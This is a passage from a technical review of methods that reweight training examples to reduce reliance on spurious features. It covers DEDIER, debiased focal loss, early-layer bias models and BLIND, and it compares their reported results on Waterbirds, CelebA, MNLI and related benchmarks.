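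Tiwari and colleagues introduced the margin to compensate for the low precision of the readout's mistakes, since mistakes on counterexamples tend to have larger margins. Their own sensitivity test on Waterbirds suggests that it adds little:

| α | β | Weight at m = 0.1 | Weight at m = 0.5 | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 50 | 53 | 92.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 35 | 48 | 92.3% | 90.3% |
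| 0.1 | 4 | 24 | 42 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 12 | 33 | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 17 | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 14 | 18 | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 23 | 29 | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 55 | 77 | 91.1% | 90.3% |

With α = 0.01, nearly every mistake gets the same weight, and worst-group accuracy is the same as with the chosen setting. Accuracy shows no steady trend as α increases. The best result, 90.8% at α = 0.2, is half a point higher, which is about as much as repeated runs of the same setting vary. A practitioner could therefore start with one fixed weight for all mistakes and add the margin only if it helps on held-out data.

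The size of that fixed weight probably matters. The smallest β in the test allows weights of up to 20, so the flat results don't cover much smaller weights. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023) tests a wider range with a related method, DeTT, which gives one fixed weight to every example that a separately trained model gets wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with a weight of 5, 84.7% with 20 and 87.5% with 50.

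Fasth and Singh (2025), in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*, replaced the margin with a statistical estimate of the readout's uncertainty. Their student's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 83.5%, compared with 80.1% for DEDIER, but this doesn't show that the new estimate is better, because they used the standard version of MultiNLI, which puts about 90% of the examples in the training set, while DEDIER's version puts only half there. They also don't report worst-group accuracy. Their pseudocode reverses the original idea by giving the highest weights to the examples on which the readout is least certain, whether or not its prediction is right.

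### The training loop

DEDIER adds the weight w to the usual distillation loss:

L = Σ [(1 − λ) · ℓ_ce + λ · w · ℓ_kd]

The weight multiplies only ℓ_kd, the part that compares the student with the teacher. Tiwari and colleagues set λ = 1, which removes the ordinary label loss ℓ_ce altogether. Labels then affect the student only indirectly, through the readout's training and the check on whether its prediction is right. Anyone looking the method up may find a different description, because the abstract on Tiwari and colleagues' Google Research page says that the readouts "mediate between teacher logits and supervised label". The published algorithm doesn't do that. It runs as follows:

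1. Give every training example a weight of 1.
2. Train the student for one epoch on the weighted loss.
3. Train the readout for one epoch on the true labels, using the student's current early-layer representations.
4. Run every training example through the readout and recalculate its weight.
5. Return to step 2.

The first epoch is therefore plain distillation. After that, the weights come from the student's current early layers, whereas DeTT and the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues fix their lists of mistakes in advance. The readout could be retrained less often, or for longer each time, but Tiwari and colleagues kept both intervals at one epoch to limit their search.

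For images, the teacher is a ResNet-50 and the student is a ResNet-18. For text, the teacher is BERT and the student is DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers. Training lasts 100 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 10 on each text dataset. The search covers 720 combinations of five values of α, four of β, three readout positions, four learning rates and three strengths of penalty on large parameters. Tiwari and colleagues use worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose among these combinations and to decide when to stop training.

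The formula doesn't rescale the weights, and on Waterbirds they average 6.7, so the total loss is several times that of plain distillation. With stochastic gradient descent, which DEDIER uses for images, multiplying the loss has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Anyone adding these weights to an existing training run should divide them by their mean or retune the learning rate. Otherwise, a change in accuracy may come from larger steps rather than from which examples got the extra weight.

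### Where the extra weight goes

Tiwari and colleagues report the mean weight in each group. Multiplying it by the number of images gives the group's share of the total weight. The table below corrects the swapped Waterbirds names and the misprinted count of blond men:

| Group | Mean weight | Share of images | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3.2 | 73.0% | 34.6% |
| Landbird on water | 39.1 | 3.8% | 22.2% |
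| Waterbird on water | 10.6 | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 49.0 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Non-blond man | 1.3 | 41.1% | 19.9% |
| Non-blond woman | 2.0 | 44.0% | 32.7% |
| Blond woman | 7.8 | 14.1% | 41.1% |
| Blond man | 19.5 | 0.9% | 6.3% |

On Waterbirds, the counterexamples' share rises from 5% to about 31%. The largest possible weight there is 55, and waterbirds on land average 49, so the readout must misclassify at least nine in ten of them. We would expect this if the readout depends on the background.

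But part of the shift comes from class size. Waterbirds on water are aligned examples, and their share also rises, from 22% to 35%. Waterbirds overall make up 23% of the images but get 43% of the weight. The effect is even stronger on CelebA, where blond people make up 15% of the images and get 47% of the weight. Most of that increase goes to blond women, the aligned group, while blond men still get only 6%. Because a weak readout's mistakes fall mostly on the rarer class, DEDIER gives the two classes nearly equal influence.

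Class size can't fully explain the weights, because counterexamples also get more weight than aligned examples with the same label. The ratio is about 12 for landbirds, 4.6 for waterbirds and 2.5 for blond people. Tiwari and colleagues present the correction for imbalance as an advantage of the method, and it may well be one. But they didn't compare DEDIER with distillation that weights the classes equally, so it is unclear how much of the improvement needs an early readout. That comparison requires no group labels and should be the first one a practitioner runs.

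### How errors, margins and weights change

Tiwari and colleagues tracked four quantities during training on Waterbirds: the readout's error rate in each group, the margin of its mistakes, the average weights and the error rate of the full student. The readout's error rate stayed highest on the counterexamples throughout. The margins of its mistakes gradually shrank, while the full student's accuracy became nearly the same in all four groups. The researchers report similar results for CelebA.

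The early layers apparently kept relying on the background throughout training. The student improved because its later layers learned to classify the bird correctly anyway, so DEDIER can work even if the early readout still makes many mistakes at the end of training.

Tiwari and colleagues credit much of DEDIER's success to weights that adapt as the student learns. With the Waterbirds settings, though, the weights don't fall much as the readout becomes less confident in a mistake. If the margin of a mistake shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, its weight falls only from 48 to 35. An image loses most of its weight only when the readout starts to classify it correctly. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a run with the weights frozen after the first few epochs, which would show whether updating them matters.

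### Results on the four datasets

Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy, then the average accuracy, reported by Tiwari and colleagues. Plain distillation and DEDIER both use λ = 1, and the Group DRO student has no teacher.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.4 / 92.6 | 90.0 / 92.7 | 76.7 / 86.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| Group DRO student | 81.1 / 87.0 | 86.4 / 93.0 | 77.3 / 82.2 | 47.5 / 50.7 |
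| Plain distillation | 84.9 / 88.6 | 84.4 / 93.7 | 74.0 / 85.0 | 51.0 / 57.3 |
| DeTT | 87.5 / 90.1 | 89.5 / 92.8 | 75.0 / 86.7 | 77.9 / 78.9 |
| DEDIER | 89.8 / 92.1 | 89.6 / 93.2 | 78.3 / 84.4 | 78.9 / 80.1 |

DEDIER has the highest worst-group accuracy of any student on all four datasets. It beats plain distillation by 4.9 points on Waterbirds, 5.2 on CelebA, 4.3 on CivilComments and 27.9 on MultiNLI, and it beats DeTT by 2.3, 0.1, 3.3 and 1.0 points, respectively. The 0.1-point difference on CelebA is within the noise, since DEDIER's accuracy there has a standard deviation of 1.67 points across runs.

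The results by group are good evidence that the Waterbirds student no longer depends much on the background. It correctly classified 94.1% of landbirds on land and 92.1% on water, and 89.8% of waterbirds on water and 90.6% on land. (The group names in this table also appear to be swapped, and are corrected here.) The student's worst group, waterbirds on water, is therefore an aligned one, and changing the background moves its accuracy by two points at most. The teacher's results show a similar pattern, so the student has copied its behaviour closely.

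### How strong are the comparisons?

Tiwari and colleagues seem to have taken most of their comparison figures from Lee and Lee rather than retraining the models. Almost all the figures match to the last digit, including the variation between runs. But Lee and Lee used a different teacher, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.8%. Plain distillation therefore fell 5.9 points short of its own teacher, not the 6.5 points one would calculate from the table above. The two teachers differed by 0.6 to 2.2 points across the four datasets, and DEDIER's was better only on Waterbirds. A gain of two or three points over DeTT is not much larger than these differences.

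For DeTT on MultiNLI, Lee and Lee report 70.2% accuracy on the worst group and 74.8% on average, while Tiwari and colleagues report 77.9% and 78.9%, with identical variation between runs. It is unclear which pair is right, so DEDIER's worst-group lead over DeTT could be 8.7 points or 1.0.

The 27.9-point gain over plain distillation on MultiNLI is even less reliable. The plainly distilled student in the table averages 57.3% accuracy, and Tiwari and colleagues report 50.7% for DistilBERT with standard training, where random guessing among three labels would score 33%. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019) reports 82.2% for the same network on this task, and Fasth and Singh's student also exceeded 80%. Both were trained on more data, but that can't plausibly account for 25 to 30 points. Sagawa and colleagues trained the larger BERT on the same half-sized training set as DEDIER and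 got 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group with standard training alone. The weak students in the table probably never learned the task properly, which may explain most of the gain.

Lee and Lee also ran an experiment that helps isolate the value of the early readout. They used plain distillation but gave a fixed weight of 50 to the examples that a separately trained model got wrong. This is close to DEDIER on Waterbirds, where the weights are nearly constant and about as large, except that the mistakes come from a different model's final output. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. DEDIER scored 3.5 points higher on Waterbirds, a difference that is probably real although the teachers differ. On CelebA it scored only half a point higher, and nearly all of the improvement over plain distillation comes from giving mistakes extra weight, whether they are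 the early readout's or the separate model's.

### With a weaker teacher, or none

DEDIER avoids group labels only while training the student, although Tiwari and colleagues stress that it beats Group DRO without them. They trained the teacher with Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, and tuned the student on validation examples with group labels. The whole procedure therefore uses at least as many group labels as training a small network with Group DRO directly. DEDIER is useful to someone who already has a robust teacher and needs a smaller model. For instance, privacy rules might prevent a company from keeping the group labels after it has trained the teacher.

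Someone without group labels would need another kind of teacher, and Lee and Lee's results suggest this is a serious problem. They trained a teacher with the method of Liu and colleagues, which doesn't use group labels for its training examples, and it reached 86.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds. Plain distillation from this teacher gave only 73.6% and DeTT gave 77.0%, while a small network trained with Liu and colleagues' method and no teacher scored 80.5%. On CelebA, DeTT was about one point better than that network. Lee and Lee suspect overfitting on Waterbirds, because both the teacher and the student classified every training image correctly. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test DEDIER with a weaker teacher.

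They didn't test it without a teacher either, and the formula doesn't cover that case, because setting λ = 0 removes the weights along with the teacher and leaves standard training. To use the weights without a teacher, a practitioner would have to multiply the label loss by w. Fasth and Singh also kept the teacher and left their label loss unweighted.

Some indirect evidence suggests that weighting the label loss could work. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, train a single network on weighted examples without a teacher. Their method, POTER, compares each training example with a small reference set of validation examples chosen by group, and gives more weight to those that resemble reference examples with the same label. Averaged over groups, POTER's weights are similar to DEDIER's. POTER puts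 36% of the total weight on the counterexamples in Waterbirds, where DEDIER puts 31%, and 11% on blond men in CelebA, where DEDIER puts 6%. POTER's worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA.

Those scores aren't directly comparable with DEDIER's, because standard training reached 62.6% on Waterbirds in Jo and colleagues' tests but 33.8% in Tiwari and colleagues' table. POTER also needs group labels to build its reference set, and two methods can give a group the same average weight while favouring different images within it. Still, the similarity suggests that weights distributed roughly like DEDIER's can be enough without a teacher.

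Mislabelled examples are the main danger in trying this. If someone has labelled a landbird as a waterbird, a readout that correctly predicts "landbird" counts as wrong, and the image may get a weight of 48. In DEDIER, the extra weight pushes the student towards the teacher's output, which may well be correct despite the bad label. Without a teacher, the same weight would push the network towards the wrong label 48 times as hard as usual.

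Jo and colleagues measured how badly label noise can affect other methods that give more weight to high-loss examples or groups. After they randomly flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% for Group DRO and from 88.3% to 52.9% for AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples when it retrains the last layer. POTER, which doesn't use the loss to set its weights, still scored 85.3%. They didn't test early readouts, but a readout's mistakes depend on the labels in the same way. Practitioners should therefore check a sample of the highest-weighted examples for wrong labels before weighting the label loss.

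## Lowering the loss on examples an early layer finds easy

DEDIER raises the loss on examples that an early readout gets wrong. An older group of methods instead lowers the loss on examples that a simple classifier gets right with confidence. The reasoning is that if spurious features are enough to classify an example, training on it mostly teaches the network to use them. Researchers developed these methods on text, where the usual test is accuracy on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS.

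### Debiased focal loss

Papers call the simple classifier a *bias model*. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, designed theirs by hand. One version saw only the second sentence of each MNLI pair, so it could use negation words but couldn't compare the two sentences. Another, aimed at HANS, used features such as how many words the sentences share. The bias model trains alongside the main model and scales its loss:

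L = −(1 − p)^γ · log q

Here p is the bias model's probability for the true label, and q is the main model's. *Debiased focal loss* is named after ordinary focal loss, which uses q in place of p. Setting γ = 0 gives standard training, and a larger γ reduces the weight of easy examples more.

With the default γ = 2, BERT's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 69.3% on HANS and fell from 84.5% to 84.0% on MNLI. With γ = 3, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose using HANS itself, accuracy was 72.0% on HANS and 82.8% on MNLI. InferSent, an older and weaker sentence encoder, gained 4 points on the hard examples of a similar dataset, SNLI, but lost 11 points on SNLI's ordinary test set.

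A bias model helps only with the features it uses. The version given only one sentence of each pair left HANS accuracy at 60.6%, no better than standard training. Someone therefore has to know the spurious feature in advance. Using an early layer to identify easy examples is one way to avoid this requirement.

### A low layer of BERT as the bias model

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attached the bias model to layer 3 of BERT's 12 layers. They expected low layers to contain mainly information about vocabulary and syntax, which is what a model needs for shortcuts such as word overlap.

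The bias model is an early readout with an attention step. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) an attention weight aᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and predicts the label from the weighted average of the layer's token representations. This adds about 0.5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. The bias model's loss updates only the bias model's parameters.

The two models set each other's example weights. With p and q as before:

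main model's weight = 1 − p if p > 0.8, otherwise 1

bias model's weight = q if q < 0.5, otherwise 1

One MNLI pair that Ghaddar and colleagues print is "right after the war" and "Just after the war ended", labelled entailment. The bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.95, and the main model gives it 0.74. In training, the main model's loss on such a pair would be −ln 0.74 = 0.30, and the weight of 0.05 would cut it to 0.015. If the bias model's probability were 0.79 instead, the pair would fall below the threshold and keep the full loss of 0.30. The bias model trains on the pair at full weight in both cases because q is above 0.5.

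The threshold makes the rule quite different from debiased focal loss for examples that are neither easy nor hard:

| Bias model's probability for the true label | Ghaddar and colleagues | Focal, γ = 1 | Focal, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.79 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

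With three classes, a bias model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 0.33. Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 then cuts the loss by more than half, while the threshold rule leaves it unchanged. However, the threshold rule cuts the weight by a factor of five when p moves from 0.79 to 0.81, so small fluctuations in the bias model can greatly change the weights of examples with p near 0.8.

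The method also adds noise to the tokens that the bias model attends to:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + aᵢ · zᵢ

Here hᵢ is the representation of token i at layer 3, and zᵢ is noise with a mean of zero. A token with most of the attention gets most of the noise, which makes it harder for the layers above to depend on that token. After training, the practitioner discards the bias model and turns off the noise.

### What each part contributes

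Ghaddar and colleagues removed one part at a time. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over six runs for their method and its variants:

| Version | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| Without noise | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
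| Without reweighting the main model | 84.0 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Without reweighting the bias model | 81.5 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

The full method gains about 9 points on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric and 13 on PAWS, and loses about a point on ordinary MNLI and QQP data. Most of the gain comes from the main model's weights. Noise alone raises HANS accuracy by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs, but adding it to the weights raises accuracy by a further 2.6 points. The full method still scores below 50% on PAWS, worse than random guessing, so the network must still rely heavily on word overlap.

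The weights achieve this while changing the loss on few examples. On MNLI, only 18% of the training examples were above the threshold. Even if those lost all their weight, every other example's share of the total would rise by only 22% (1 ÷ 0.82). On Waterbirds, by contrast, DEDIER multiplied the counterexamples' share by six. Ghaddar and colleagues' method therefore probably works mainly by reducing the weight of the examples from which the model most easily learns the spurious feature, and only slightly by increasing the counterexamples' share.

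Ghaddar and colleagues chose the layer and both thresholds by their accuracy on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS, the same sets they report results on, which is a serious weakness. They acknowledge that this isn't ideal, and they reduced the problem by using one configuration for all three tasks. They found similar results with layer 3 or 4, an upper threshold of at least 0.8 and a lower threshold of 0.5. But a practitioner who doesn't know the spurious feature has no such test set to tune on, and can expect smaller gains.

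The results still compare well with other methods. The 71.2% on HANS is close to the 72.0% that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reached with hand-built features, also after tuning on HANS. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) trains its bias model separately and then freezes it. It gets a much better PAWS score of 57.4%, but only 85.2% accuracy on ordinary QQP data.

In *DBR*, a more recent paper, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) hide the words that most influence a prediction and train BERT to give a similar output without them. On the same hard sets, they report 68.6% on HANS, 59.2% on FEVER-Symmetric and 41.8% on PAWS, all below Ghaddar and colleagues' figures, though accuracy on MNLI doesn't fall. They don't compare their method with Ghaddar and colleagues'. Their figures for standard training match those in the table above to the last digit, so both papers probably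 took their baseline from the same source.

### When the bias model becomes too good

When the bias model is not reweighted, the main model scores 6.6 points lower on HANS and 1.7 lower on MNLI itself. This is because the bias model then also learns to classify hard examples and gives their true labels a high probability, which lowers the main model's loss on the examples most useful for training it.

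| Dataset | Bias model's training accuracy, reweighted | Not reweighted | Examples above 0.8, reweighted | Not reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 67.9% | 69.7% | 18% | 23% |
| FEVER | 70.8% | 85.7% | 16% | 28% |
| QQP | 87.6% | 92.9% | 30% | 44% |

The usual version of MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, so the extra five percentage points are about 20,000 pairs. That is a modest number for such a large fall on HANS, so the extra pairs are presumably unusually valuable. They may include many counterexamples, since the missing weight would have applied to exactly the examples the main model finds hard.

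Ghaddar and colleagues give the example of a pair, labeled contradiction, that combines an offer of help with the sentence "He told them not to ask him to lift a finger". The reweighted bias model gives the true label a probability of 0.1, so the pair would keep its full weight. Without reweighting, the bias model gives it 0.89, and the weight would be 0.11. The main model gives the true label only 0.39, so it still has plenty to learn from pairs like this one.

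The restraint on the bias model is strongest early in training. As the main model improves, q rises above 0.5 for more examples, and the bias model then trains on them at full weight. The layer that the bias model reads also keeps changing as the main model trains. It is useful to track the share of examples above the threshold during training, because a steady rise may mean that the bias model has started to learn the task.

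*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) treats the counterexamples in the training data as noisy labels for the bias model, because they interfere with its learning of the spurious feature. It generates synthetic aligned images and trains the bias model only on those, so the model can't memorise the real counterexamples.

*PriFT* (2026) questions whether weights should come from the model in training. It concerns the fine-tuning of large language models, where each token of a response gets its own weight. Weights based on the current model's predictions change as the model trains. In tests with LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model worked better under every weighting rule tried, and copies that had already had some fine-tuning worked less well. These experiments didn't involve spurious features or early layers, but they are a reason to compare changing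 weights with frozen ones.

### Predicting whether the model will succeed

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, replaced the bias model with a *success detector*. This is a linear classifier that reads the encoder's output and predicts whether the main model will classify the example correctly. It never sees the task's labels, only whether the main model was right. If success is predictable without knowing the task, the argument goes, the main model probably relied on something simple. The weight on the main model's loss is

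w = (1 − s)^γ

where s is the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened. Suppose γ = 2 and the detector predicts success with a probability of 0.9. If the main model is right, the weight is 0.1² = 0.01. If it is wrong, s is 0.1 and the weight is 0.9² = 0.81. A failure that the detector confidently expected also gets a weight of 0.01. Orgad and Belinkov tried lowering the weight only for predictable successes, but this worked less well.

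They tested the method on two tasks. The first was to classify tweets as happy or sad, where 70% of the happy training tweets were in African American English and 70% of the sad ones in mainstream American English. The second was to identify people's occupations from short biographies, with gender as the spurious feature. The *gap* below is the difference between the two demographic groups in how often the model recognises a class, combined over classes as a root mean square. The last column is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women in the training data. All results are for BERT:

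| Training | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.9% | 0.267 | 86.4% | 0.136 | 0.81 |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 0.240 | 82.6% | 0.137 | 0.69 |
| JTT (Liu and colleagues) | 76.7% | 0.194 | 84.6% | 0.136 | 0.76 |
| Detector of race or gender | 76.2% | 0.124 | 83.4% | 0.122 | 0.60 |

On the tweets, BLIND reduced the gap by a tenth, while JTT, the two-stage method of Liu and colleagues, reduced it by more than a quarter and kept slightly more accuracy. On the biographies, neither method changed the gap. BLIND weakened the link between the gap and the share of women more than JTT did, but lost nearly four points of accuracy. The method in the last row uses BLIND's loss with a detector trained on demographic labels, and does better than BLIND on every measure of bias in the table.

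JTT had one advantage over BLIND, since Orgad and Belinkov used demographic labels to help choose its settings. They chose BLIND's settings without these labels, taking the most aggressive ones that kept accuracy above 95% of the best achieved on the task. This rule is useful to anyone without group labels, and one could also try it with Ghaddar and colleagues' thresholds. However, it tends to lower accuracy almost to the limit. On the biographies, BLIND's accuracy is 82.6% and the limit is about 82.1%.

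The detector is weaker than its accuracy of 76% on the tweets and 85% on the biographies suggests. It recognised 94% and 95% of the main model's successes, but only 22% and 33% of its failures. These figures imply that the main model was right on about 75% and 84% of the examples, so a detector that always predicted success would be almost as accurate. In practice, BLIND mostly lowers the loss on examples that the main model already classifies correctly.

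Ordinary focal loss lowers the loss on easy examples without a detector. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) studies it on natural language inference, treating it as debiased focal loss without the bias model. Orgad and Belinkov didn't compare BLIND with ordinary focal loss. They ran a control that trained the detector on random labels, and it behaved like standard training, but this control can't show how much of BLIND's effect comes from the detector and how much from lowering the loss on easy examples.

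BLIND also only partly fits among the early-layer methods, because it uses the encoder's final representation. Core features should be available at that depth too, so a predictable success may just mean that the example is easy. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2024) fits better because it places a success detector on every layer. It also replaces the loss weights with adversarial training, which pushes each layer to carry less information about which examples the detectors flagged. On the tweets, its BERT model had a gap of 0.137, compared with 0.202 for BLIND and 0.243 for standard training in the same table. A variant that kept the detectors but raised weights as JTT does had a gap of 0.168. Most of the paper's comparison figures for the biographies match Orgad and Belinkov's almost exactly, so that part is not an independent replication.

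In a less encouraging outside test, *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods for reducing gender bias in recognising emotions from speech. For each emotion, one gender outnumbered the other 20 to 1. They judged BLIND without gender labels almost identical to standard training. With one of their two speech encoders, the gender gap was 0.19 under standard training and 0.20 under BLIND on podcast recordings, and 0.28 and 0.24 on acted speech. Weighting the examples by gender frequency, which requires gender labels, reduced the gaps to 0.08 on podcast recordings and 0.17 on acted speech.

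However, Lin and colleagues used a milder version of BLIND, setting γ to 0.7, whereas Orgad and Belinkov searched values from 1 to 16. At 0.7, an example whose outcome the detector predicts with 90% confidence keeps a fifth of its weight. Lin and colleagues also froze the speech encoder, so the loss weights could affect only the small classifier on top of it.

### Raising and lowering compared

Take 100 training examples, of which 95 are aligned and 5 are counterexamples. One practitioner multiplies the loss on the five counterexamples by 20. Another divides the loss on the 95 aligned examples by 20:

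| | Weight on aligned examples | Weight on counterexamples | Total | Counterexamples' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the five | 95 × 1 = 95 | 5 × 20 = 100 | 195 | 51.3% |
| Lower the 95 | 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 9.75 | 51.3% |

Both runs weight a counterexample 20 times as heavily as an aligned example, but the total loss is 20 times as large in the first run, and so are the steps under plain stochastic gradient descent. The first run may become unstable, and the second may train so slowly that the method appears not to work. Adam, the optimiser that Ghaddar and colleagues used, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor largely cancels out. Even with Adam, a penalty on large parameters added to the loss counts for 20 times as much, relative to the examples, in the second run as in the first.

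As with DEDIER, dividing by the mean weight solves this. The mean weights are 1.95 and 0.0975, so after division both schemes give aligned examples a weight of 0.51 and counterexamples a weight of 10.3. Mathew (2026) normalises this way in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, and *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) divides each batch's loss by the sum of the batch's weights.

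Normalising the weights within each batch can undo the down-weighting when counterexamples are rare. If 5% of the data are counterexamples, about 19% of random batches of 32 contain none. Every example in such a batch has a weight of 0.05, and dividing by the batch's total weight makes them all count as much as they would without weighting. Dividing by the average weight over the whole dataset, or by a running average over many batches, avoids this.

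If every example is either clearly easy or clearly a counterexample, lowering the weights of easy examples is equivalent, after normalising, to raising the weights of counterexamples. Real data also contain examples in between, which the methods treat differently. DEDIER leaves the weight at 1 whenever the readout is right, even if only just, while Ghaddar and colleagues leave it at 1 unless the bias model is confidently right. An example whose true label gets a probability of 0.6 is therefore weighted like an easy example in DEDIER and like a counterexample in Ghaddar and colleagues' method.

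Suppose that 25 of the 95 aligned examples are of this middling kind. With the same factor of 20 as before, the shares of the total weight become:

| Examples | Raise the mistakes | Lower the confident successes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 easy | 35.9% | 10.4% |
| 25 middling | 12.8% | 74.6% |
| 5 counterexamples | 51.3% | 14.9% |

Lowering gives most of the training to middling examples. This is reasonable if they are hard because the spurious feature is weak or absent in them, since the network then has to learn the core feature. Lowering also spreads the training over 30 examples instead of concentrating half of it on five, which should reduce the risk of memorisation. But if the middling examples are aligned ones in which the bias model is slow to pick up the spurious feature, the network will keep learning that feature from them. Raising is then the better choice, provided the readout's mistakes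 are counterexamples.

Label noise is a reason to lower the loss on easy examples rather than raise it on hard ones. A mislabelled example that could get a weight of 55 from DEDIER on Waterbirds would usually keep a weight of 1 under Ghaddar and colleagues' rule, and its influence would grow only because the easy examples count for less. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026), which fine-tunes language models for mathematics, lowers the weight of tokens that are currently too hard for the model as well as those it has mastered, leaving the most weight on those in between. This should offer some protection against bad labels, but on Waterbirds it might also suppress the counterexamples, which are the hardest examples for a network that relies on the background.

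*Patterning in Practice* (2026) sets the weights of training examples without relying on their difficulty. It studies a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, that favoured long and heavily formatted ones. The method estimates how changing the weight of each training pair would affect the reward model's loss on easy and hard parts of a benchmark, calculates the weights that should produce the desired change, and retrains the model with them. Examples of medium difficulty then need no special rule, but the method requires a benchmark that separates the spurious feature from real quality.

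Whether weights raise or lower an example's loss, their effect can also fade during long training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports this in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains theoretically why it happens once a network can separate its training data. Penalising large parameters restores some of the effect, as does batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch. Group DRO needed a strong penalty or short training for a similar reason. Text models usually train for only a few epochs, which may be part of why mild weights were enough on MNLI.

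Neither lowering nor raising an example's loss can make a network unlearn a feature. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that current weighting methods for fine-tuning multiply the loss by a non-negative number, which can shrink or enlarge an example's gradient but can't reverse it. An aligned example with a weight of 0.05 still pushes the network towards using the background, but less strongly. If all 100 examples are aligned and equally easy, dividing every loss by 20 and then normalising is identical to standard training.

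## Choosing the layer

Both ways of weighting examples depend on the layer that the readout uses. A small classifier must be able to detect the spurious feature from that layer, but not enough of the core feature to correct the mistakes that the spurious feature causes. On Waterbirds, a readout too close to the input may not detect water, so its mistakes are close to random. A readout too close to the output also detects the type of bird, so it classifies many landbirds over water correctly and never flags them.

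### Measuring the trade-off

A practitioner can measure both conditions at once by comparing a readout's accuracy on aligned examples with its accuracy on counterexamples:

gap at layer k = accuracy on aligned examples − accuracy on counterexamples

Suppose 1,000 held-out images include 50 labelled counterexamples, and the practitioner trains the same kind of readout at five depths of an invented network:

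| Layer | Accuracy on 950 aligned | Accuracy on 50 counterexamples | Gap | Counterexamples flagged | Aligned images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 30 | 285 |
| 2 | 88% | 14% | 74 points | 43 | 114 |
| 3 | 94% | 22% | 72 points | 39 | 57 |
| 4 | 96% | 48% | 48 points | 26 | 38 |
| Final | 98% | 70% | 28 points | 15 | 19 |

Layer 1 is too early because its readout makes many mistakes of every kind. By layer 4, the core feature has begun to correct the readout. The gap also equals the readout's recall minus the share of aligned images it flags. At layer 2, this is 86% − 12% = 74%. A readout that flagged images at random would therefore have a gap of zero, however many it flagged.

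Layer 2 has the largest gap, but layer 3 catches only four fewer counterexamples and raises half as many false flags. With 50 counterexamples, the accuracy on them has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so the two-point difference between the gaps is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Layer 3 is the better choice if false flags are harmful, for instance when the weights multiply the label loss and some labels are wrong.

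Class imbalance can produce a large gap by itself. For instance, always predicting "not blond" on CelebA gives a gap of 86 points without using gender. Among blond people, the gap is zero because this rule misclassifies both women and men. The practitioner should therefore calculate the gap separately within each class and average the results.

### Finding counterexamples to measure with

A simple rule can sometimes find the counterexamples. In QQP, duplicate questions tend to share many words. In *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) counted the words two questions have in common and divided by the length of the longer one. They treated pairs with a ratio above 70% as aligned if they were labelled "duplicate" and as counterexamples otherwise. For ratios below 30%, they did the reverse. One of their examples is "Is there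 a tutorial on how to use Quora?" and "How do I start using Quora?". This pair is a counterexample because the questions are duplicates but share only two words out of nine, a ratio of 22%.

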